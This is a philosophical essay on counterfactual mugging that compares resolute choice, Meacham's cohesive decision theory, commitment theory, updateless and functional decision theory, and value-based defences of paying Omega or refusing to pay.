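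Suppose an agent heard about Omega's deal the day before and resolved to pay on tails. Resolute choice supports paying, because the resolution already allowed for tails. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni denies that a mere intention can bind a later self that remains free to ignore it. McClennen's practical argument does not clearly answer him. It shows that being resolute is a valuable trait, but having taken Schelling's drug is also valuable when a robber comes to the door. To show that the resolute act is rational, McClennen needs the traveller's standard for judging the act to include the plan itself, and giving up separability amounts to assuming that it does.

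David Gauthier, another philosopher who gave plans some authority, set a stricter condition in his 1994 article "Assure and Threaten". An agent should go through with a plan only if it can expect to do better by going through with it than if it had never adopted the plan. The hitchhiker passes this test because she is poorer but alive, and without the plan she would be dead. Gauthier thought that a person whose threat has failed does not pass, because carrying out the threat would leave her worse off than if she had never made it.

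An agent that resolved to pay Omega and then saw tails is in much the same position as the person whose threat failed. Paying would leave it $100 poorer, whereas it would have lost nothing had it never made the resolution. By Gauthier's test, the agent should therefore pay the driver but not Omega, although defenders of updateless choice usually treat the two cases together. On McClennen's view it should pay both, because he judges a plan by its prospects when the agent adopted it.

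Neither view applies to the agent in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. Meacham notes that rules like these require an agent to act against its current ranking at least when it has planned or committed itself in advance, and Nesov's agent has done neither.

### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Meacham proposed a rule that agents can follow without having made a plan. He was arguing against the view that a decision theory is not to blame for disasters that happen only to agents who cannot bind themselves in advance. Part of his argument was that a rule can help even these agents avoid such disasters.

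His main example is Satan's Apple, which Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne described in 2004. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (half the apple, then a quarter, and so on) and offers them all to Eve over two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. But if she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden and she will lose 10 units. Accepting one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so whatever Eve does about the other pieces, she does better by accepting the one in front of her. She therefore accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself in advance to stop after the hundredth piece, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden.

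Meacham's rule, which he calls cohesive decision theory, lets an agent act as if it had bound itself. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, where a decision problem consists of the agent's degrees of belief at the time, its utilities and the acts open to it. The value of a strategy S is

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

The sum runs over all possible worlds w. The term iu(w) is the utility the agent initially gave to w, and ic(w : S) is its initial degree of belief in w, on the supposition that it acts in accordance with S. This degree of belief is an ordinary conditional probability in the evidential version of the rule. In the causal version, it measures how likely following S would be to bring about w. The agent should do what the strategy with the highest value assigns to its present decision problem.

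Meacham does not discuss counterfactual mugging, but his rule applies to it directly. The two strategies to compare differ only in whether an agent who has seen tails pays when Omega asks. In the evidential version, if a is the agent's initial probability of ever being part of Omega's deal, the strategy of paying is worth 4,950a dollars more than the strategy of refusing. This is positive however small a is, so the agent should pay. The agent uses its knowledge that the coin landed tails to identify which decision problem it is in, but not to rank the strategies.

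The causal version is less clear. If following the strategy doesn't influence Omega's prediction, paying on tails costs 50a dollars and gains nothing, so the agent should refuse. It should pay only if following the strategy counts as influencing the prediction.

Unlike a simple appeal to the $4,950, the rule treats Omega's existence and the result of the toss alike, since neither fact affects the ranking of strategies. Treating them alike means the calculation must again include No-mega, the imagined being who rewards agents who would have refused Omega.

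### Whose credences the rule uses

The result depends on which degrees of belief count as "initial". Meacham considers using the first ones the agent ever had, but is uncomfortable with this because he sees no reason to prefer an agent's first beliefs to its last. He is more attracted to what he calls ur-priors, the degrees of belief the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. He also mentions Dennis Whitcomb's suggestion to use the initial beliefs of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

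He offers a second formula for an agent that doesn't know its initial beliefs. It uses the agent's current utilities instead of its initial ones and averages over what the agent now thinks its initial beliefs might have been. Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to have started out giving heads a probability of one half or certain of tails. Ignoring how likely the deal was, it values paying at 0.5 × $4,950 + 0.5 × (−$100), which is $2,425. The agent's past affects this value only through the agent's current beliefs about it.

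Meacham's cohesive decision theory closely resembles the original version of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. In both, the agent ranks whole strategies from a prior and then performs whichever act the best strategy assigns to the present situation. Dai describes the agent as a computation that Omega may also be running, while Meacham describes it simply as someone with beliefs, desires and options.

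Meacham stresses that his rule requires no willpower, plans, foresight or earlier commitment. It therefore applies to Nesov's agent, where resolute choice does not, but it also needs a different justification. Unlike the resolute traveller, who made a resolution in the desert, Nesov's agent can appeal only to a commitment it would have made.

Meacham reports that several people asked him why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial beliefs when it has current ones. He replies that it is hard to ask this without assuming an answer. If "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility in the standard way, the critic has assumed that the standard theory is right. If it means following cohesive decision theory, the agent is already doing what is reasonable by its current beliefs. This is a fair answer to the charge of incoherence, but someone who refuses to pay can likewise reply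 that the case against refusing assumes cohesive decision theory, so it favors neither side.

Meacham argues that a version of cohesive decision theory is justified to the extent that its prescriptions are intuitively correct. Satan's Apple supports the theory well, because Eve ends up with a result she would have wanted to avoid at every point. That support doesn't extend to the mugging, because someone who refuses to pay Omega after tails gets the result she prefers both then and afterwards. A person could therefore adopt his rule because of Eve's case and still regard paying Omega as one of its drawbacks.

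He admits that the rule has counterintuitive results in other cases. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a local bar but believes she will probably drink if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under cohesive decision theory she should go, despite that belief. The visit would be safe if she had really committed to staying sober, but the mere fact that she would have made that commitment doesn't stop her from drinking.

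Meacham also sketches a global version of the rule, in which a strategy covers every possible agent and each does its part in the best arrangement for all of them. He presents it as extending the way the original rule coordinates one agent's acts at different times. The global version shows how little the original rule depends on the earlier self being *oneself*. If a person can be subject to commitments that nobody made, it isn't obvious why they must be commitments she would have made.

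### Loyalty to a past self

Elias Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, tries to keep the recommendation to pay without calling it rational. He starts with a blackmail case in which Omega threatens to publish something embarrassing unless a person pays $100. Making the threat is slightly bad for Omega, so it only threatens people it predicts will pay. Anyone would therefore want to have committed to refusing beforehand. Because many situations are like this, Schmied proposes that people make a "great commitment" now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed themselves to. Decision theory would then study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study how people should force their future selves to be irrational.

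The great commitment is a psychological relative of Son of X. Its instructions depend on a commitment the person never made, but she does make the great commitment itself, on a particular day. If she made it last year and Omega surprises her tomorrow, she has an actual commitment that applies to the case, even though she had never heard of Omega. Schmied thinks people can commit themselves this way, just as someone who tells herself to get up early may do it even when she doesn't feel like it. He also thinks the difference between Son of CDT and Son of EDT hardly matters for people, because nobody was predicting them accurately enough before they committed themselves.

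He calls the great commitment tautologically good. One of his readers objected that it would cover only what a person learns after making it, and that a broader commitment would look worse to her at the time. Suppose someone learned ten years ago that a coin landed tails, and today considers committing to pay in a mugging based on that toss. The commitment would have been worth making eleven years ago, but today she can see that it would only lose her $100. Whether a commitment is good therefore depends on when she would have made it, and the great commitment is tautologically good only if that time is now.

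Schmied tests the idea by adapting a case from the philosopher William MacAskill. A person sees a live bomb in the left-hand box, while choosing the right-hand box would only cover her living room in glitter that takes hours to clean up. Omega put the bomb there because it predicted that she would choose the right-hand box, and its predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. Before the prediction, she would have gladly accepted that tiny risk of burning to death to avoid almost certainly spending an afternoon cleaning. In Schmied's telling, she weeps, reaches for the glitter, finds that she can't betray her past self and takes the bomb. He thinks this makes her choice humanly intelligible, whereas Meacham's theory would have to call it rational.

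It may well be intelligible, but it is less clear what kind of reason loyalty gives her. She says she would hate herself if she took the other box. But DiGiovanni already allows for agents whose resolutions either leave them with a present desire to keep their word or make refusal impossible. Loyalty could add a separate reason only for an agent that can refuse and wouldn't much mind having refused. Schmied says little to persuade that agent, beyond describing an attitude it lacks.

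Loyalty is also a weak basis for paying when nobody made the great commitment. People usually owe loyalty to someone who asked something of them or relied on them. The past self of Nesov's agent did neither, unlike the past self of an agent who made the commitment. Schmied himself prefers a different framing to commitment theory, and he believes the theory ultimately fails because nobody can avoid metaphysical questions about what makes such choices correct.

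### What an unmade commitment can show

Political philosophers have had a similar argument about hypothetical consent. John Rawls defended principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that an agreement nobody made does not bind anyone. He imagined owning a painting that he would have sold for $100 on Monday, before learning on Tuesday that it was valuable. It would be absurd, he argued, for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed to on Monday.

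Much like Dworkin's owner, the refuser would have agreed to a deal when she knew less, was never asked, and has since learned something that makes the deal a bad one. If she had signed a contract on Monday, her ignorance would be no excuse, but she didn't, and what she would have done then seems to be just a fact about a person with worse information.

Hypothetical consent sometimes matters. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would have consented. But she relies on hypothetical consent because she can't ask him and because it is good evidence of what he wants. The agent facing Omega has no such reason to consult its earlier self, because it is awake, knows what it wants, and knows more than it did before.

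A defender of paying can point out that the owner of the painting got nothing for being willing to sell on Monday. An agent willing to pay Omega had a chance of $10,000, even if it had never thought about the matter, because Omega predicts what agents will do and doesn't check whether they made a commitment first. On this account, paying after tails is like paying an insurance premium after a year without a fire, when the insurer would have paid out if there had been one.

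The insurance comparison doesn't show that an agent that refuses to pay is cheating. If Omega is accurate, that agent would have received nothing on heads, so it was never insured and owes no premium. Only an agent that pays was insured. Refusing is therefore not unfair, and fairness can't be what requires the payment.

The best reply I can construct for the defender gives up the idea that the earlier self has any authority.

 

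This argument uses the imagined commitment to identify which policy was best, and bases the case for paying on that policy. Compare two agents with the same values and the same prior. One spent a minute last year making Schmied's great commitment, and the other would have made it if anyone had mentioned the idea. It seems odd that rationality should require only the first to pay $100 because of that minute. *Coherent Care*, a LessWrong essay sympathetic to updateless choice, describes an agent as a collection of related decisions with a continuity of purpose. If that is right, an agent whose policy depends on which commitments it happened to think of fails to act as a single agent.

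The refuser can answer that the minute mattered because it changed the first agent's options or desires. She can add that refusing is compatible with continuity of purpose, since she and her earlier self both wanted money and differed only in what they knew. The defender then has to show that an agent who has seen tails should still be choosing between policies, and an argument for that would apply equally to an agent with no earlier self.

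## Paying because the choice is of a policy

An agent that has seen tails can treat its choice as whether to hand over $100 now, or as which policy to follow, knowing that Omega's prediction depended on the policy. A policy of paying brings both the loss on tails and the prize on heads. This defence of paying doesn't rely on a promise, a plan or an earlier self. But the agent still has to rank the policies, and the ranking depends on whether it uses the odds from before the toss or the odds it has now.

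### The two rules

Write w for a way the world might be, o for what the agent has observed, P for its prior and U for utility. An updateful agent chooses the act a with the highest value of

Σ P(w | o) × U(w, a)

An updateless agent chooses the policy π with the highest value of

Σ P(w) × U(w, π)

and then does whatever π assigns to o. Both sums run over every w. In the mugging, w is either heads or tails, and the agent has something to decide only on tails, so the two policies to compare are paying on tails and refusing on tails.

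Refusing is worth $0 under both rules. Once the agent has seen tails, P(heads | o) is 0 and P(tails | o) is 1, so the updateful rule values paying at

0 × $10,000 + 1 × (−$100) = −$100

The updateless rule leaves both probabilities at one half and values paying at the familiar $4,950.

The updateful calculation includes the $10,000 that an agent who pays would have won on heads, but multiplies it by zero, the probability of heads once the agent has seen tails.

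The updateful rule ranks acts by the agent's posterior, while the updateless rule ranks policies by its prior. People who defend paying often treat these two changes as one, but an agent could make either without the other. An agent that ranks policies by its posterior values the policy of paying on tails at −$100 and the policy of refusing at $0, so it refuses. An agent that ranks single acts by its prior, counting what each act implies about Omega's prediction, values paying at $4,950, so it pays.

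| | Ranks by the prior | Ranks by the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Compares acts | Pays | Refuses |
| Compares policies | Pays | Refuses |

In this case, whether an agent has a reason to pay depends only on which probabilities it uses, not on whether it evaluates acts or policies. The fact that it is choosing a policy is therefore not enough to justify paying.

### Dai's rule and its repair

Wei Dai's original proposal was one of these mixed rules. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return an output Y. Dai then asks what follows if S returns Y on X. Any program that runs S on X will get Y, and so will any program logically equivalent to S, even if nothing physical connects the two.

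Dai treats each way the world might be as a program that may contain S, and he writes E₁, E₂ and so on for the histories of what happens when these programs run. For each possible output Y, the algorithm forms a probability distribution P_Y over the histories. It then returns the output with the highest value of

Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) × U(E₁, E₂, …)

The algorithm uses X only to work out which events its output will settle, and never conditions on X. It can ignore a possible world if the program for that world never runs S on X and doesn't depend logically on what S would return. This check usually discards the same worlds that updating would. In the mugging, the algorithm keeps the heads branch because Omega predicts there what S returns after tails.

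The prize is a reason to pay only if the agent judges that its output affects what Omega predicts. Dai leaves that judgment to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that he doesn't specify.

Dai later changed the rule to choose whole policies. abramdemski and JoshuaFox call the two versions UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1, and they give an example in which only the second is reliable. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two answers differ. An agent using UDT 1.0 has to guess its own answer in the other case. If it assigns probability p to having said $10 there, then saying $10 is worth 10p dollars and saying $20 is worth 20(1 − p). It says $10 whenever p is above two thirds, so expecting to say $10 in both cases can lead it to do so. An agent using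 UDT 1.1 compares all four policies and chooses to always say $20, which is worth $20. Always saying $10 is worth $10, and the two policies that give different answers are worth nothing.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the repaired rule as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and M(f, E) measures how likely history E is if the agent implements f. The agent finds the best mapping, f*, before it looks at any input. When an input X arrives, it returns f*(X). As long as it remembers f*, it never has to calculate expected utility again.

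Agents have good reason to choose whole policies because their responses to different observations sometimes need to fit together. That reason doesn't apply to counterfactual mugging, because the agent has only one observation to respond to and Dai's first rule already requires it to pay.

An agent who ranks policies by her prior can still learn, because a policy can make her choice depend on what she finds out. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) argues otherwise, using the example of someone who starts out thinking she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus, tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. MacAskill argues that if she went by her prior, she would have to choose avocado, which is absurd. Abram Demski replied that a better policy is to take whichever she turns out to like. Suppose her prior gave avocado a 60% chance of being her favourite. Always taking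 avocado would get her the better sandwich 60% of the time, while taking whichever she likes would get it every time. The second policy therefore ranks higher by her prior, and following it means taking the hummus.

Demski's reply is correct, and it shows that an updateless agent can respond to everything it learns. "If tails, pay" is a response to tails too. But when the agent decides which response is best, it gives the heads branch as much weight as it did before learning how the coin landed. In the sandwich case this makes no difference, since what she does on learning that she likes hummus doesn't affect how things go if she likes avocado.

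### Alice's low card

*Embedded Agency* describes a card game with the same structure as the mugging, but with smaller sums and an ordinary opponent. Alice draws a high or a low card, with equal probability, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whichever card she has. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high, so he does best by stating what he really believes. They play only once, and Bob sits in another room where he can't read Alice's face.

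If Alice shows her card whenever it is low, she loses nothing on low cards but a dollar on high ones, because Bob can infer that a hidden card is high. Her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob learns nothing and states a probability of one half, so she loses 25 cents every time.

Hiding a low card corresponds to paying Omega, and showing it corresponds to refusing. Hiding a low card costs Alice 25 cents, but a policy of hiding low cards saves her 75 cents when her card is high. At even odds, the policy saves her an average of 25 cents a game. Showing low cards only some of the time is worse than always hiding them. If she shows them with probability r, Bob's estimate on seeing a hidden card is 1/(2 − r), and her average loss is 1/(2(2 − r)) dollars. That is 25 cents if she never shows a low card, about 33 cents if she shows half of them, and 50 cents if she shows them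 all.

The game makes the updateless choice seem more natural than Omega's offer does, because people follow policies like Alice's all the time. A politician who says "no comment" only when a rumour is true may as well confirm it, so a sensible one also declines to comment on false rumours. However, politicians expect more questions, and a consistent refusal to answer protects them next time, whereas Alice plays only once. When she looks at her low card, she knows that showing it would save her 25 cents and that she isn't holding the high card that a policy of hiding her card would protect. Someone who thinks the agent should refuse to pay Omega should also think Alice should show the card.

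### What the link to Omega's prediction contributes

The updateless calculation counts Omega's prediction in favor of paying. Under CDT, this is a mistake when Omega has already examined the agent, since nothing the agent does now can cause a past prediction. Functional decision theory (FDT) offers an answer to this objection. As Levinstein and Soares (2020) explain in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, an agent following FDT asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome, whereas an agent following CDT asks which physical act would. Two copies of the same function must logically return the same output, even without causal contact, and the paper calls this relation subjunctive dependence. If Omega made its prediction by running the agent's decision procedure on the news that the coin landed tails, then the choice and the prediction are outputs of the same function, and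 the agent should evaluate them as changing together.

How far does this get the agent toward paying? Let h be the probability that the agent gives to heads when it chooses. Let c be the strength of the link to the prediction, meaning how much more likely the prize is on heads if the agent's procedure outputs "pay" than if it outputs "refuse". The advantage of paying, in dollars, is

10,000 × h × c − 100 × (1 − h)

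| | Perfect link (c = 1) | No link (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Judged from the prior (h = ½) | +$4,950 | −$50 |
| Judged after conditioning on tails (h = 0) | −$100 | −$100 |

The two quantities multiply, so the prize adds nothing if either is zero. With even odds on the coin, even a very weak link is enough, since paying is better whenever c is above 0.01. But an agent that has conditioned on tails has set h to zero, so even with a perfect link the prize adds 10,000 × 0 × 1 = 0. For this agent, FDT establishes only that it would have won $10,000 in a case it now knows did not happen.

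An agent that follows EDT agrees to pay before the toss but refuses afterwards. Since abramdemski and JoshuaFox assume that the agent regards its decision as strongly correlated with Omega's simulation both times, the correlation can't explain why it changes its mind.

Whether FDT recommends paying depends on the version. In the paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that sets out the theory, which MacAskill quotes, the ideal agent picks the act with the best hypothetical outcome, "even if that means imagining worlds in which her observations were different". An agent that reasons this way leaves heads at its prior probability and pays. The reader of DiGiovanni's essay who expected a follower of FDT to refuse was assuming that the agent conditions on its observation first. Both agents accept subjunctive dependence, so subjunctive dependence can't explain why only one of them pays.

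The prior is not enough without the link either. Soares and Fallenstein separate the two ideas with blackmail cases. In one, a researcher has written a computer virus that would cost both him and an artificial trading agent at least $150 million. The agent can stop the virus by sending him $100 million. He can perfectly predict the agent from its source code, and he will release the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. If the virus is already out, CDT recommends paying, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. An agent that chooses its policy from the prior sees that refusing would have kept the researcher from releasing the virus, so it refuses.

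In a second version, the researcher works from a copy of the agent's original code. CDT treats the copy's behaviour as causally independent of what the agent does now, so it recommends paying even if the agent evaluates whole policies from the prior. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that updateless decision theory must also have the agent consider what follows logically from its algorithm having a certain output. They admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of these logical counterfactuals.

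The blackmail cases are persuasive, but they support paying Omega less well than one might expect. Against a perfect predictor, an agent that refuses blackmail never receives a demand, so it loses nothing and never regrets its policy, while an agent that would pay loses $100 million. An agent that pays Omega does lose money, in the one case it knows is actual. So a person can think that agents should choose policies that prevent threats and still see no reason to give up $100 for a prize that was never going to come.

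MacAskill also doubts that the link is as well defined as FDT requires. Someone might predict choices in Newcomb's problem from the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. That predictor isn't running anyone's decision procedure, so FDT would treat the correlation as merely statistical and recommend taking both boxes. By the same reasoning, if Omega used nationality to predict who would pay, a follower of FDT would set c to zero and refuse even before the toss, however accurate Omega was.

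MacAskill thinks that even when a predictor runs an algorithm, there may be no fact about whether it is the same one the agent runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute the same function if the foreign minus sign means "positive", and different functions if it means "negative". This is a problem for FDT, but it matters less for the dispute over paying, since a refuser can grant a perfect link between the prediction and the choice and still point out that heads has probability zero.

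### Separate verdicts on acts and procedures

Perhaps the two sides don't disagree. Kenny Easwaran, the philosopher who reported the puzzle of the beggar and the god, suggested this in a comment on Schmied's essay. He wrote that CDT and EDT evaluate actions, while FDT evaluates algorithms for making decisions, or what the statistician Leonard Savage would have called the one "grand" decision about what to do in every contingency. Easwaran thinks CDT and FDT are both right, but about different questions. People expect the best algorithm to output the best act, but he thinks Newcomb problems show that it sometimes doesn't. He compares this to the conflict between act utilitarianism, which tells people to do whatever has the best consequences, and rule utilitarianism, which tells them to follow the rules that have the best consequences. He said he had been hinting at this point in his papers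 on FDT, including a 2025 article in *Theory and Decision* with Ben Levinstein and Ted Shear.

MacAskill proposes a similar division. Philosophers can evaluate acts, characters, dispositions or sets of rules, each of which he calls an evaluative focal point. In his global expected utility theory, the right one of each kind is the one that maximizes expected utility. In a prisoner's dilemma, a causal version of this theory can hold that defecting is the right act but that the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. MacAskill objects to calling such a person's cooperation "rational irrationality", because that suggests that a single thing is both, when in his view the act is irrational and the disposition that produced it is rational.

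In the mugging, this would mean that it is rational to be disposed to pay but irrational to pay. Paying is irrational under a principle MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, by which someone who is certain what state the world is in and what each option would bring her should take the option that brings her the most. An agent that has seen tails knows that it will lose $100 if it pays and nothing if it refuses.

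This is a helpful way to describe the disagreement, but the agent still has to pay or refuse. If the evaluation of acts determines what the agent should do, it should refuse, and the reconciling view amounts to the case for refusing plus some praise for payers. MacAskill seems content with that. If the evaluation of procedures determines what the agent should do, it should pay, but we still need an explanation of why a verdict on procedures should govern an act. If neither does, the agent knows two facts about rationality but not what to do. The comparison with utilitarianism suggests the same problem, since act and rule utilitarians can agree about which rules are best and still disagree about whether to break one when breaking it would do more good.

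The favourable verdict on the procedure is also open to an objection. Before the toss, the disposition to pay is worth $4,950, but an agent that evaluates it after seeing tails, using what it then knows, will find that it costs $100. Schmied raises this objection to MacAskill's theory for a coin that was always going to land tails. His reason is that heads drops out of the evaluation once the agent learns the result, even if the agent is evaluating something larger than an act, and this applies to an ordinary coin too. So evaluating procedures separately supports paying only if they are evaluated from the prior.

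### The builder and the agent it built

Someone who designs an agent is well placed to evaluate procedures. Followers of every theory discussed so far can agree that a designer who finishes the program before Omega examines it and before the toss should build an agent that pays. Soares and Fallenstein make the same observation about blackmail, where under CDT an agent should pay the blackmailer but a designer should build agents that refuse.

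A commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* tries to turn the designer's reason into a reason for the agent. The commenter suggests that an agent should do what its creator would want it to do, a rule another reader called "pass the buck" decision theory. The agent imagines that its creator had unlimited time to write a table listing the best output for every input, and it returns the entry for the input it has received. Since the creator was coding before the toss, the entry for tails is to pay.

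The joke has a point, because a designer who already knew that the coin had landed tails would build an agent that refused to pay, and a designer who had built an agent that pays would want it to keep her $100 once she heard the result. An agent that wants to please its creator must therefore choose between her wishes at the time of coding and her wishes now. The comment's answer is her wishes at the time of coding, which brings back the question of why the agent should act on odds that everyone involved has since abandoned.

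### Demski's objection to keeping the questions apart

Demski rejects the reconciliation because he thinks that a shared purpose holds a single agent's many decisions together, much as an animal's organs and habits work together. Good advice should serve that purpose, so it shouldn't set the agent's decisions against each other. Telling an agent to adopt a policy of paying and then telling it on tails to keep the money seems to do exactly that. (He has a separate argument, which concerns what it takes to put an agent into a decision problem at all.)

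This is a good reason to want the verdicts on acts and policies to agree, but they could also agree on refusing. Demski considers a more precise version of the objection, in which an agent is in conflict with itself if some other procedure would be better from the point of view of each of its decisions. By this test, an agent that refuses Omega is not in conflict. It makes only one decision, the one after tails, since on heads Omega predicts that same decision. If the agent ranks its options after tails by its posterior, no procedure is better than refusing.

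Alice has two decisions to make, one for each card, and the test doesn't require her to hide her low cards either. If she shows low cards, she loses nothing when her card is low and a dollar when it is high. If she hides them, she loses 25 cents either way. Hiding therefore gives up 25 cents when her card is low to save 75 cents when it is high. To conclude that she should hide, she has to weigh the two cases against each other, and the even weights that favour hiding come from the prior. Demski allows that an agent may refuse Omega if it wants utility in the world where it actually finds itself, so whether refusing defeats the agent's purpose depends on what the agent cares about.

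## Paying because of what the agent now wants or believes

A person can agree with Hedden about time, update on tails in the textbook way, and still have a reason to pay Omega. She might care how things would have gone on heads, even though she knows the coin landed tails. Or she might suspect that she is a simulation Omega is running to find out what she would do. Both reasons come from her present desires and beliefs, so neither depends on an earlier self, a plan, or a prior she no longer holds.

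### Caring about the branch that didn't happen

An agent should pay if v, the value it places on a dollar it would have had on heads relative to a dollar it actually has, is more than one hundredth. The agent is still certain that the coin landed tails, but it can also be certain whether it *would have won* $10,000 on heads, because that is a question about the actual world. The prize now enters the calculation through the agent's values instead of its probabilities.

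Caring about what happens on heads gives the agent a reason to pay only if its choice is linked to Omega's prediction. If Omega predicts correctly with probability q, an agent that pays would have won on heads with probability q, and an agent that refuses would have won with probability 1 − q. Paying is therefore associated with an expected gain of 10,000(2q − 1) dollars on heads. If the agent values a dollar on heads v times as much as a dollar on tails, it should pay the $100 when v(2q − 1) is above 0.01.

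| Omega's accuracy | Weight on heads above which the agent should pay |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.02 |
| 60% | 0.05 |
| 51% | 0.50 |
| 50.5% | 1 |

The last row is the ex ante threshold, because an agent that gives both branches equal weight still chooses as if the odds were even.

This defence doesn't work for orthodox CDT, however much the agent cares about heads, because handing over $100 after tails doesn't cause Omega's prediction. A follower of CDT therefore expects to lose $100 by paying, whether v = 1 or v = 0. The defence does work for EDT, because paying is excellent evidence that Omega would have handed over the $10,000 after heads. A follower of EDT disregards that evidence only because it doesn't care about heads. If the same agent gave heads a weight above 0.01, it would pay, even though it would still condition on tails.

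Concern of this sort may look less strange if it resembles concern for other people, a comparison Scott Alexander makes in a passage quoted in the blog post *"Counterfactual mugging" a.k.a. "charity"* (2018). In Alexander's version of the mugging, God asks for $5 and would have given $1,000,000, so giving that unrealized gain a weight above one in 200,000 would be enough to justify paying. Alexander then imagines a poor person telling a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich, and that if it had gone the other way, the poor person would have given money to anyone who would have done the same. The poor person then asks for some money now. This appeal has some force, but partly because the poor person exists and can spend the money, which gives even a rich person who cares only about actual people a reason to give. In the mugging, the person who would have enjoyed Omega's $10,000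 is the agent itself, in circumstances that never arose.

### What an updateless agent might be thinking

In 2010, a LessWrong contributor described three things an updateless agent might be thinking as it hands over the money.

On the first view, the agent regards all possible worlds as equally real. It acts in all of them at once, and sometimes makes one world worse to make another better. The worlds differ only in their weights, which are the probabilities the agent's builders assigned to them when they wrote its code.

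Even if all worlds are equally real, it doesn't follow that an agent should care about them equally. The philosopher David Lewis believed that every possible world is as real as ours, and that "actual" works like "here", picking out whichever world the speaker is in. But in his 1986 book *On the Plurality of Worlds*, he denied that this should make anyone indifferent to what happens in our world. People want good things for themselves and those around them, and someone very similar doing well in another world doesn't satisfy that desire.

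On the second reading, only one world is actual, but the agent still cares about the others as much as before. After paying, it is happy to know that it would have received $10,000 on heads. This is the weight defence with v set by the prior odds. For a fair coin v is 1, a hundred times what the agent needs to justify paying. One reader doubted that the first two readings differ by more than a label on one of the worlds, and that label makes no difference to whether the agent should pay.

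The contributor preferred a third reading, in which the agent cares only about the actual world, and there only about doing the right thing. "Right" means whatever maximizes the formula its builders gave it. The formula still assigns heads a probability of one half, but this number no longer represents a belief of the agent. Such an agent resembles a deontologist, someone who thinks acts can be right or wrong regardless of their consequences. It pays the $100 because paying is right, and it doesn't mind the loss.

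Another reader objected that this description fits any agent, even one that always takes the first option on the list. The contributor meant the reading as a way to picture an updateless agent, not as an argument for becoming one, so the objection may not apply to the contributor's claim. But it still shows that the third reading can do little to justify paying, because an agent whose formula used the posterior would refuse to pay and fit the description equally well.

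The third reading also led the contributor to a variant called the True Counterfactual Mugging, in which Omega demands utility instead of money. The contributor concluded that an updateless agent of the third kind can't give up any utility, because doing the right thing gives it all the utility it could want, so it gains overall whatever Omega takes.

Something similar holds for the agent with a weight on heads. If v is 0.05, the prize it would have won is worth $500 to it, so paying $100 leaves it $400 better off by its own standards, and "mugging" is the wrong word. Paying would be a sacrifice only if Omega charged more than $500, and at that price the agent's concern for heads would no longer justify paying. Anyone who thinks a rational agent should accept a real loss after tails needs a different argument.

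### Values that refer to the agent's own situation

Wei Dai has suggested that updateless decision theory seems to give bizarre advice in cases like the mugging because it leaves out indexical values, which refer to the agent's own position, such as wanting to have $100 *oneself*. The utility function in Dai's theory takes histories of possible worlds as its input, but not which history the agent is in or which person the agent is within it. An agent with this kind of function can want the tails history to go well, but not for the reason that the agent is in it.

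Dai calls this assumption implicit and not wholly intentional, and sees no clear way to drop it without losing the attractive features of updateless choice. Humans seem to have indexical values, though Dai is unsure whether they are philosophically justified. If the diagnosis is correct, many people who refuse to pay do so because refusing gets them something they want that the theory cannot represent, not because they have made a mistake about probability or policies.

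Demski has sketched a framework that allows both kinds of agent. The agent can be uncertain about what it ought to care about, and it groups the possible worlds by the answer. A policy is faulty only if some other policy does at least as well for every group and better for at least one. If heads and tails fall into the same group, paying is better by $4,950 on average. If they fall into different groups, paying gains $10,000 for one and loses $100 for the other, so neither policy is faulty and the agent may keep its money. Demski says the details aren't worked out.

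The framework doesn't specify how an agent should sort the worlds. But it makes the dispute look less like one about the rules of rational choice, since two agents could follow the same rule and respond differently to Omega because only one of them sees "which way did the coin really land?" as a question about what matters.

### Risks already borne

Economists faced a related problem when they studied people who violate expected utility theory. Under that theory, a person can evaluate what happens if a coin lands one way without considering what would have happened if it had landed the other way. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that someone whose preferences don't work this way shouldn't start ignoring the other outcome once the coin has landed, because a risk she has borne can still affect how she values what is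 left.

His example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than just give it to either of them. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that their mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. She tells him that he has had his chance. Her refusal is consistent with her preferences because she sees giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss as different from just giving it to her.

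Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain the mother's preference by supposing that chances, meaning objective probabilities rather than degrees of belief, have value in themselves. Both children then keep part of the benefit of a fair toss however the coin lands, and the mother would destroy that benefit if she went back on the result. A second toss after Abigail's win would also be unfair, because it would leave Abigail with an overall chance of one quarter and Benjamin with three quarters.

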